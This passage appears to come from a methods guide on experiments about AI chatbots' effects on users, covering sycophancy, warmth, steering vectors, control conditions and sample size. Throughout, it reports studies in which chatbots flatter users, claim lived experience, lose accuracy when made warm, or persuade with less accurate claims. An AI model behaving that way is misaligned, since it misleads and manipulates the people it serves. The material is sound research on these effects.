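Pre-written answers give the most control. Steyvers and colleagues combined their three levels of doubt with three lengths, so they could separate the effects of doubt and length. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Doubt lowered people's confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it without helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones. If a system prompt both added doubt and lengthened replies, the two effects might therefore cancel out. The shortest version avoids invented reasons such as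 the one about the carts and is the closest to a "not sure" label.

Even pre-written answers cannot always isolate a feature. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people imagine themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on it. The researchers varied whether the verdict took the reader's side and whether the tone was friendly or machine-like. Tone made no difference to how right people felt, so it cannot explain the effect of the verdict. But the arguments also differed between verdicts, since the same arguments can hardly support opposite conclusions.

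The same researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which was told in a system prompt to treat the user's actions either as justified or as unjustified. People felt more in the right when the model took their side, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.07 in the earlier study, which used pre-written responses. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. People may be harder to sway about their own conflicts, and they could also argue back. Users of the agreeable AI were less willing to apologise or make amends. An exploratory analysis found that this AI mentioned the other person less often, which might be the reason. Testing a chatbot that agreed with the user but also described the other side would help to settle the question.

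System prompts are cheap and realistic, but they standardise only the instruction. Costello warns in *Integrating Generative AI into Experiments* that a change in the prompt does not correspond exactly to a change in the model's behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two models warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training them to be warm. Accuracy fell, though by less and less consistently than with training. "Warm" may therefore not mean the same thing in a study that used a prompt as in one that used training.

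As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' errors. Reply length also explains little of the effect of warmth. Longer replies had slightly fewer errors, and adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. This adjustment is less risky than the one in the table of follow-up questions, because both versions received the same questions and no user shaped the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold replies may still differ in other ways.

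To vary warmth by selection, a researcher has the model draft perhaps ten replies to each message, then sends the warmest to one group and a random one to the other. (Hackenburg and colleagues used selection to make chatbots more persuasive.) The researcher can first discard drafts that give a different answer or are much longer than the rest, which keeps content and length roughly equal between the groups. However, the treatment is weaker because the warmest of ten similar drafts may not be very warm.

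The cleanest way to test the "not sure" label is to change only the interface. The researcher can save a set of answers and show them to both groups, with labels for one group only. In a live conversation, once a label prompts someone to ask "why?", the groups see different answers as well as different screens.

Researchers can also keep the AI the same and change what people hear about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The videos were all under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and similar graphics. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The same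 effect appeared in a second study of 604 people nine months later. In that study, people who saw the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

That video explained how language models produce text, while the tool video covered which tasks they suit. The extra caution might therefore come from knowing how the models work rather than from thinking of them as machines. Chen and colleagues gave up some realism to keep the videos alike, since real messages about AI also differ in length, source and style.

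### Steering vectors and dose-response curves

Most of these methods switch a feature on or off, but a steering vector can also set the feature's strength. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a trait.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a vector for relationship-seeking. This covers human-like behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and attempts to bond with the user. They assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. They then adjusted the vector v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting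 it made the second kind more likely. In the trials, they replaced the activations a at one layer of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, with

a + λv

where the multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompts partly because users can get a model to abandon its prompted instructions. In simulated conversations, users asked the AI partway through to change its manner. Prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. However, this test used steering multipliers of ±1.5, stronger than any in the main trials. Steering may be easier to override at ±0.5.

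A calibration study with 297 people tested whether raising the multiplier (λ) steadily increased how relationship-seeking the AI seemed. Participants rated three ready-made conversations and one of their own, each at a different multiplier, and ranked sets of replies. Between −1 and +1, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly, and coherence showed no significant trend. If users perceive equal steps in λ as equal, a curve in the main trials' results reflects how people respond to relationship-seeking rather than unevenness in the multiplier's effect on the AI.

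In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 took part to the end. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of 20 combinations of the five multipliers, a type of topic (emotional matters or UK policy) and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. A second trial used the same factors, but its 1,506 participants had one session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so differences between the trials' results are only suggestive.

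The next table compares the positive multipliers with the negative ones in the four-week trial. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
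| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thought that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Thought that AI is conscious | +4.9 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Most of these outcomes did not rise steadily with the multiplier. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues captured such bends by fitting curves of the form

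Y = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³

along with terms for the other factors. A straight line passes through any two points, so a study with two conditions cannot detect a bend at all. Detecting one takes at least three doses, and fitting the cubic term takes at least four.

Suppose that the true curve for engagement is 60 + 4λ − 4λ². Engagement is then 52, 57, 60, 61 and 60 at multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A researcher comparing the ordinary model (0) with the friendliest one (1) would find no effect. One comparing −1 with +1 would find a rise of 8 points and might recommend making the AI as friendly as possible. Both would miss the peak at 0.5. Actual products may be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models, and the median model released in 2025 matched a multiplier of about 0.28.

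A two-way comparison can hide an effect, as one measure in the trial shows. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The rate was highest with moderately friendly versions but was also raised with the coldest ones. The difference between the averages for positive and negative multipliers was not significant (p = 0.387), but the curved relationship between multiplier and rate was.

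The number of sessions mattered as much as the dose. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. A single-session study would have measured the 11-point gap but not its decline.

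Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the study ending. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

An experiment with a single session would also have missed changes in belief. A month after one conversation, the AI's relationship-seeking had no significant effect on whether people thought AI was conscious (+0.9 points) or expected to seek companionship from it (+1.3).

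The treatment still changed more than one feature of the AI. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so people may have become attached partly because the AI agreed with them. Using five doses doesn't separate the effects of friendliness and sycophancy, because the two rise together. The definition of relationship-seeking also included claims of lived experience, so the effect on beliefs about consciousness may have come from people believing what the AI told them about itself. A friendly AI that made no such claims might not have had that effect.

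### Checking that the manipulation worked

A manipulation check tests whether the AI's behaviour changed as intended and in no other way. To test for the intended change, people who do not know which version they are reading score a sample of transcripts for the feature, such as warmth or doubt. A language model then scores all of the transcripts, and the researcher compares its scores with the human ones on the sample. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed well with people on whether a reply explicitly endorsed or rejected a user's actions, but not on whether it did so implicitly or was neutral. They based their main results on the explicit cases. They also confirmed that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

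Asking participants how they perceived the AI is also useful, because changing one feature can affect how people perceive another, and the code won't show this. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, and the average answer was 83.6 out of 100 when it had memory and 33.0 when it didn't. But even among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13.2 points higher than the cold ones, so friendliness had made the AI seem better at remembering.

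In the second half of the check, the researcher looks for side effects, especially on accuracy and length, by sending the same questions to both versions before the trial and comparing the answers. Showing that accuracy did not change requires an equivalence test, which passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within the range the researcher will accept. Suppose both versions are right about 80% of the time, and the researcher will accept a difference of up to 3 points. With 500 questions per version, the standard error is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 points, so the interval extends 4.2 points either way and is too wide to fit between −3 and +3. With 2,000 questions per version, it extends 2.1 points, and the test passes if the observed difference is under 0.9 points. Pairing the two answers to each question usually narrows the interval further.

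The test questions should resemble what participants will write. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most of their warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a check that used only those tests would have missed the warm models' extra errors. The gap in errors between the warm and original models was also wider, at 11.9 points, when the user's message expressed sadness. A check that used neutral questions would therefore be too lenient for a study of emotional conversations. If a check fails, the researcher can revise the treatment before the trial or add a third version that shares the side effect but lacks the feature.

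The check covers only the model that the researcher tested, so participants have to use the same one. The researcher should specify a dated version, because one product name can cover several models. In their tests of commercial models, Cheng and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates an update that users criticised as overly sycophantic. A replication with the updated model could have started from a more agreeable AI under the same name. Storing a copy of an open model avoids this problem and keeps the model from changing during the study. The AI should also carry nothing over from one participant to the next, because one person's treatment would then depend on what earlier participants said.

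The researcher should also save the full system prompts, the settings that control how random the replies are, and every message with its timestamp and the participant's assigned version. Anyone who later suspects that the doubting assistant's effect came from its longer replies can then compare word counts between versions.

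## Choosing what the AI is compared with

An AI's measured effect depends on what the AI is compared with, so one experiment can find several effects for the same AI. In their study of economic decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann tested an ordinary chatbot and a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic version than with the ordinary one. Compared with using no chatbot, the more sycophantic version made almost no difference.

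Researchers mostly choose from seven kinds of control condition.

| Control condition | Question it answers | What else differs from the treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Does using this AI change the outcome? | Time spent on the problem, and any new information |
| The default AI | Does the altered feature matter? | Nothing, if the manipulation is clean |
| The same content as static text | Does conversation add anything to the information? | Users can steer a chat towards other content |
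| A search engine | What happens when people switch from search to AI? | Speed, sources and the effort of reading |
| A human adviser | Does an AI differ from a person in the same role? | Both the advice and people's opinion of the adviser |
| An AI chat on an unrelated topic | Does the content of the chat matter? | Only the treatment group has just thought about the topic |
| Reflection without AI | Does the AI add anything to stopping to think? | Any facts or arguments from the AI |

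The right comparison depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. Suppose pupils answer, on average, 7 questions out of 10 correctly with a textbook, 6 with an AI assistant and 6.5 when the assistant labels the answers it is unsure of. The assistant's maker should compare its two versions and add the labels, while a school that already has the textbooks should compare the assistant with those and keep using them.

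The default AI is a poor control if it already has the feature being tested. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, both the agreeable chatbot and the default one made participants less likely to discover the hidden rule, so comparing only those two would have shown little harm from sycophancy. Defaults also vary between products. To find out how typical their ordinary chatbot was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent its 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot.

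### Text, people and search engines as controls

An AI may change beliefs just by supplying facts, which a page of text could do more simply. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, with 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. An AI system wrote the refutations, and participants received them as an article or in a chatbot conversation. The control group received AI content in the same formats on neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls.

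The refutations reduced belief in the rumours, and the article worked about as well as the chatbot. But only 10% of participants read the article, so the margin of error for comparing the formats was about 1.7 times as wide as it would have been with an even split. The experiment could therefore have detected only a large advantage for the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with static messages in their persuasion experiments.

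Replacing the AI with a human adviser changes both the advice and people's beliefs about who is giving it. Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of those beliefs in an experiment with 801 people, which they added to their paper for its March 2026 publication in *Science*. As in their experiment on tone, participants read a verdict on an imagined conflict. An AI had written every verdict, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. People who believed this rated the verdict's quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted its source more, but the verdict swayed them no more than it swayed the others. Real human advisers would probably have had a different effect, because their advice would have been different. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

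Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about politics may well search the web instead, so a control group that does no research cannot show the effect of switching from search to AI. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with a search engine or with one of three chatbots. Participants rated true and false statements on four topics, including immigration and climate change, researched two of the topics, and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed when people rated statements a second time without researching them.

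Doing research increased participants' belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The difference between AI and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues count this as practical equivalence because the interval "fully encloses" the range of effects they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. An equivalence test requires the opposite, that the range enclose the interval. This may only be a wording mistake, but "as effectively" is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The results are still evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people misinformed. Chatbot users were also slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

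Since that trial, many search engines have started showing an AI summary with the results, so participants assigned to search today might use AI without meaning to. Chatbots can now usually search the web. A researcher who repeats the trial should record what appeared on each participant's screen.

### Reflection without a chatbot

A chatbot that asks questions makes people stop and think, which they could also do without it. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested such a chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. For each participant, they selected a conspiracy theory that the person had rated at least 6 on a 0–10 agreement scale. One group talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts without introducing any facts. Another group wrote down their doubts, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing the theory. Belief fell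 in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. If the researchers had tested only the chatbot, they might have attributed the change to the AI.

The experiment does not show that reflection lowers belief either, because no group skipped the exercise. Ratings would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean, since the researchers selected theories that people had just rated highly. Suppose many people are each equally likely to rate a theory 4, 6 or 8 on any given day. Those who answer 6 or 8 enter the study, with an average rating of 7. When the researchers ask them again, their average falls to 6, although nobody has changed their mind.

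Belief also fell among people who wrote reasons for their theory, and among another group who reflected on ordinary statements about food. Regression to the mean would produce both results. Another possible explanation is that people who try to justify a belief discover how little they know about it. A group that rated the theory twice, with an unrelated task in between, would show how much of the fall was due to reflection.

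### One version per person, or several

In a between-person design, each participant uses one version of the AI, and the researcher compares different people. In a within-person design, each participant uses several versions, and the researcher compares each person's results across versions. The within-person estimate is more precise because stable differences between people, such as prior knowledge, cancel out. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between people's scores on two tests is 0.5. With 200 people, half using each version, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is √(2²/100 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.28. If all 200 use both versions, it is √(2 × 2² × (1 − 0.5) / 200) ≈ 0.14.

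A crossover design is a within-person design in which some people use version A and then B, while the others use B and then A. Experience with the first version can affect results with the second, a problem called carryover. Suppose people answer ten questions with the assistant's "not sure" labels and ten different questions without them. The labels add 0.5 correct answers, and practice adds 0.4 in the second round. People who start with labels also learn which kinds of question the AI gets wrong, and this adds 0.2 after the labels are removed.

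| Group | First round | Second round | With labels minus without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels first | 6.5 | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| Labels second | 6.0 | 6.9 | +0.9 |

The average of the two differences is 0.4, a little below the true effect of 0.5. Averaging cancels the effect of practice, which raises the score with labels in one group and the score without them in the other. The average is still too low because only people who started with labels carry what they learned from them into a round without labels. If everyone had used the labels second, the estimate would have been 0.9, nearly twice the true effect. Comparing only the first rounds gives the true effect but uses only half the data.

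Anchoring is another kind of carryover, in which people stay close to an answer they have already seen or given. If Dev estimates the population of Canberra with the AI's help and then again without it, the second estimate will probably be close to the first. Using new questions in each round avoids this. A break between rounds can reduce other kinds of carryover, but it won't restore the opinion someone held before a persuasive conversation, so studies of attitudes usually give each person only one version, as Cheng and colleagues did.

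Some experiments combine the two designs. Luettgau and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who used search, and also compared the topics each person had researched with topics they hadn't. But reading about one topic, such as immigration, might change someone's views on an unresearched one, such as criminal justice, which would make research look less effective than it was.

### A sycophantic chatbot that brought people closer together

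Conlon and Schwardmann used a within-person design in which no one made the same decision twice. Each of about 1,500 American adults faced ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. The researchers took all thirty from earlier work in economics, so they could not pick tasks that favoured a particular result. In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of being lost. In others, they estimated a tax bill, invested money or rated their support for a policy.

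After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The software then randomly assigned that decision to one of three conditions:

- No chat: participants went straight to their final decision.
- Baseline chat: they talked to a chatbot designed to match the style and sycophancy of products like ChatGPT.
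- More sycophantic chat: the chatbot had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Each participant experienced every condition at least three times. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. Each began with an editable, prewritten message about the task and the participant's leaning.

For each task, one of the two leanings counted as "up", such as sending a substantial amount, and the other as "down". Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average final choices of the people who leaned each way. They estimated

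Y = α + β₀U + β₁TU + β₂TD + ε

where Y is the final choice, U is 1 for people leaning up, D is 1 for people leaning down, and T is 1 if they had a chat. The effect of the chat on the gap is β₁ − β₂. A positive number means that people moved apart, and a negative one means that they moved closer together. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Compared with no chat | Leaning up (β₁) | Leaning down (β₂) | Change in the gap |
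| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline chat | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chat | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth, even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased that share to 77% and removed most of the narrowing, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the more sycophantic version runs from about −0.10 to 0.04, so any divergence is likely to be very small.

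The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the narrowing had a p-value below 0.10. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a widening at that level. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction. Carryover does not seem to explain the result either, since the narrowing was similar in the first five tasks (0.18) and the last five (0.24).

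The 0.22 may still be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind there, even at random, moved towards the other group. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's certainty about the better option, the overall narrowing dropped to 0.13, which was still clearly different from zero.

Most of the 249 researchers who made predictions expected the baseline chatbot to push people apart, and only 10.0% expected at least as much convergence as occurred. They had just been asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge may have influenced the predictions.

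Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users learn from the chatbot and allow for its bias. Suppose a user expects 62% of a chatbot's arguments to support whatever they are leaning towards. If only half do, the user should take this as a sign that they were leaning the wrong way. If 77% do, a user who doesn't know the chatbot is unusually sycophantic will mistake the excess for real support. This would explain why making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence.

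Several patterns fit this account. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. It also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, who presumably know better what to expect. These are only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the number of facts or people's experience with AI. A direct test would be to warn some participants that the chatbot is unusually sycophantic. If the explanation is correct, the convergence should return.

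People who chatted spent about three more minutes on the decision than those who did not, so the extra thought, rather than the chatbot, may explain the difference between the two groups. Longer chats did not bring people closer together, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because all the chats were of similar length and participants partly chose when to stop. A fourth condition, in which people wrote about the decision for three minutes without AI, would show what the chatbot adds.

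### Which findings on sycophancy conflict

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), three groups in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the ordinary version, one used a version instructed to validate their views, and one used a version instructed to challenge them. A control group chatted with an AI about owning cats and dogs. Across the experiments, the validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones made them less so. The ordinary chatbot had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study.

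Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, so the 1.03-point effect in their live conversations is the difference between an affirming AI and a disapproving one. On average, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 with the affirming AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The affirming AI caused the whole difference if people who consulted no AI would have averaged 4.2, but none of it if they would have averaged 5.2, in which case the disapproving AI made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues note that they had no neutral baseline, and that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A group that did not chat would avoid this problem.

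The researchers also use "sycophantic" for different amounts of agreement. Cheng and colleagues' affirming AI endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, so it is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot than to their more sycophantic one. The next table sorts the results by what the researchers compared.

| Comparison | Conlon and Schwardmann: economic choices | Rathje and colleagues: political attitudes | Cheng and colleagues: personal conflicts |
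| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary AI vs no AI on the topic | Gap narrows by 0.22 SD | No effect found | Not tested |
| Extra-sycophantic AI vs no AI on the topic | No significant difference | More extreme and certain | Not tested |
| Agreeable AI vs critical AI | Not tested | More extreme and certain with the agreeable AI | 1.03 points more in the right with the agreeable AI |

Cheng and colleagues' result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because an agreeable AI can leave people surer of themselves than a critical one does even if both leave them less sure than they would be without AI. Rathje and colleagues traced the effect on attitudes to one-sided facts rather than validation. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

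The findings truly conflict only when extra-sycophantic AI is compared with no AI on the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann's interval excludes all but a tiny divergence, while Rathje and colleagues found that attitudes became more extreme. The topics may explain the difference. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot can tell them little that would change their minds, but few have thought about how to split $3 with a stranger. The instructions and outcomes also differed. Stating an attitude had no financial consequences, whereas most of the economic decisions involved real money.

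The studies also conflict on why people respond as they do. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation requires users to discount a chatbot's agreement to allow for sycophancy, but Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair". People might discount agreement out of habit without thinking of it as bias, but neither finding supports the explanation.

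In a separate study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive, and found no difference in belief in true and false political statements. Knowing the facts about immigration is different from having an extreme opinion on it, so this result need not be another contradiction. Their measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would have missed someone who went from mild to strong agreement.

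People's preferences also seem to differ between studies. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming AI's replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Both results make sense if people prefer an AI that agrees with them the usual amount over one that criticizes them, but do not want one that agrees even more.

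An experiment could test whether the topic explains why earlier studies disagree about extra-sycophantic AI. Researchers would randomly assign people to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, an extra-sycophantic one or a critical one, with the same instructions and measures for gun control and economic decisions. If the extra-sycophantic chatbot pushed people apart on gun control but not on the economic decisions, the topic would probably explain the disagreement. If it had the same effect on both, the earlier results probably differed because of the studies' instructions or measures.

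## Testing several features at once and choosing the sample size

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more features, called factors, and randomly assign each person to one of the possible combinations. This lets them answer several questions with one sample. For example, an experiment could assign each person to one of four chat conditions and to either gun control or economic decisions.

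The maker of the invented assistant might want to know whether the "not sure" label reduces acceptance of wrong answers, and whether long answers increase it. Combining the label (present or absent) with answer length (short or long) gives four versions. Suppose 770 people each use one version, and the true acceptance rates for wrong answers are as follows.

| | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
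| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 48% | 34% | −14 points |
| Long answers | 52% | 46% | −6 points |
| Average | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the versions of the other factors. It is −10 points for the label and +8 points for length, because acceptance averages 41% with short answers and 49% with long ones. Both estimates use all 770 people, while two separate experiments of the same precision would need 1,540 in total.

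An interaction is the difference between a feature's effects at two settings of another feature. The label lowers acceptance by 14 points with short answers and by 6 with long ones, so the interaction is 8 points. A company that has chosen long answers should expect the label to lower acceptance by 6 points, rather than by the average of 10.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If a label cut acceptance from 50% to 40% on medical questions and from 10% to 8% on arithmetic, its effect would be 10 points on the first and 2 on the second. As a proportion, the effect would be the same, because acceptance would fall by a fifth in both cases. The researcher should therefore choose the scale in advance.

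### Sampling topics as well as people

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more topics than they tested, and effects can vary a great deal between topics. If Conlon and Schwardmann had used only their coffee-bag task, they would have reported that the ordinary chatbot made people differ more from one another. They used thirty tasks, and they also tested each set of chatbot instructions with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, which lets them check whether the result depends on the model.

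If the researcher picks topics at random from a larger set, the standard error of the average effect across that set is roughly

√(s² + τ²/k)

where s is the standard error that comes from sampling people, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across topics, and k is the number of topics. Suppose s is 3.6 points and τ is 8 points. The standard error is 5.4 points with four topics and 3.8 with forty. Recruiting more people reduces only s. With four topics and a million people, the standard error would still be 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend 8 points either way.

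Adding topics takes little extra work, because the software can give each participant a different one. The extra topics help only if they are varied, since a researcher learns little about medical questions from forty questions about capital cities. The same applies to anything else the researcher wants to generalise over, such as AI models or the wording of a system prompt. Batista and Griffiths used a single hidden rule, so their experiment cannot show how much the effect of a sycophantic chatbot varies from puzzle to puzzle.

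### Nineteen models, 707 issues and eight strategies

The 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, covered an unusually large number of issues and models. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 individuals, all UK adults. They gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations with the AI averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

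The first conversation in the first experiment covered ten issues. For the rest, the researchers built a list of 697 positions. They took topics from the website of the polling firm YouGov and had GPT-4o write further positions, half liberal and half conservative, on 90 sub-topics from housing costs to defence. They removed topics that were about named individuals or too specific to the UK. The results therefore cover a wide range of policy questions, but not opinions about politicians.

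The software randomly assigned the model, its training, its strategy and whether it had information about the user. The next table gives each feature's effect on persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Feature | Change in persuasion | Persuasion without it | Did the researchers randomise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 (GPT-4o), +3.6 (GPT-4.5) | 6.1, 6.9 | Yes |
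| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | 10.6 | No: they compared existing models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | 8.6 | The version, but not what OpenAI changed in it |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 | Yes |
| "Use facts and evidence" instead of "be persuasive" | +2.3 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | 8.5 | Yes |

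A reward model is a second model that picks the most promising of several candidate replies. The researchers tested two open models with a reward model, with fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, with both, and with neither. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points. Neither this effect nor the interaction between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.558 for the interaction). If the groups were equal in size, the p-values imply that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 1.2 points. A large interaction is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

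The effect of scale is less certain than the table suggests. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of how persuasive each model is, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this by giving a set of open models the same conversational training. Among those models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The second interval is wide despite tens of thousands of participants because the study included only a handful of such models.

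The 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the predicted gain from a hundred times more computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's further training of the model. That seems likely, but OpenAI's methods are not public and the experiment cannot show which change caused the gap.

A very large sample lets researchers detect small effects. The effect of personalisation was 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. With a sample a tenth of the size, the interval would have run from about −0.2 to 1.1, and the researchers could not have told whether personalisation had any effect.

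Six of the eight strategies were each based on a theory of persuasion: supplying information, telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, citing what other people think, imitating parliamentary debate, and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the user's views before arguing. The seventh let the model mix these freely, and the eighth simply told it to be persuasive. Supplying information worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

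Hackenburg and colleagues think information works because it fills the conversation with factual claims, and strategies that produced more claims did persuade more (r = 0.77). This evidence is correlational, because they did not randomise the number of claims separately. With only eight strategies, the interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. A strategy that adds claims may also make the AI sound more expert. To test the explanation, researchers could keep the strategy fixed and randomly vary how many claims the AI makes.

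The same features that raised persuasion often lowered accuracy. An AI with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated this way with the information strategy, compared with 78% with the other strategies. In open models, the reward model lowered the share by 2.2 points. The researchers randomised both the strategy and the use of the reward model, so these falls in accuracy are causal effects.

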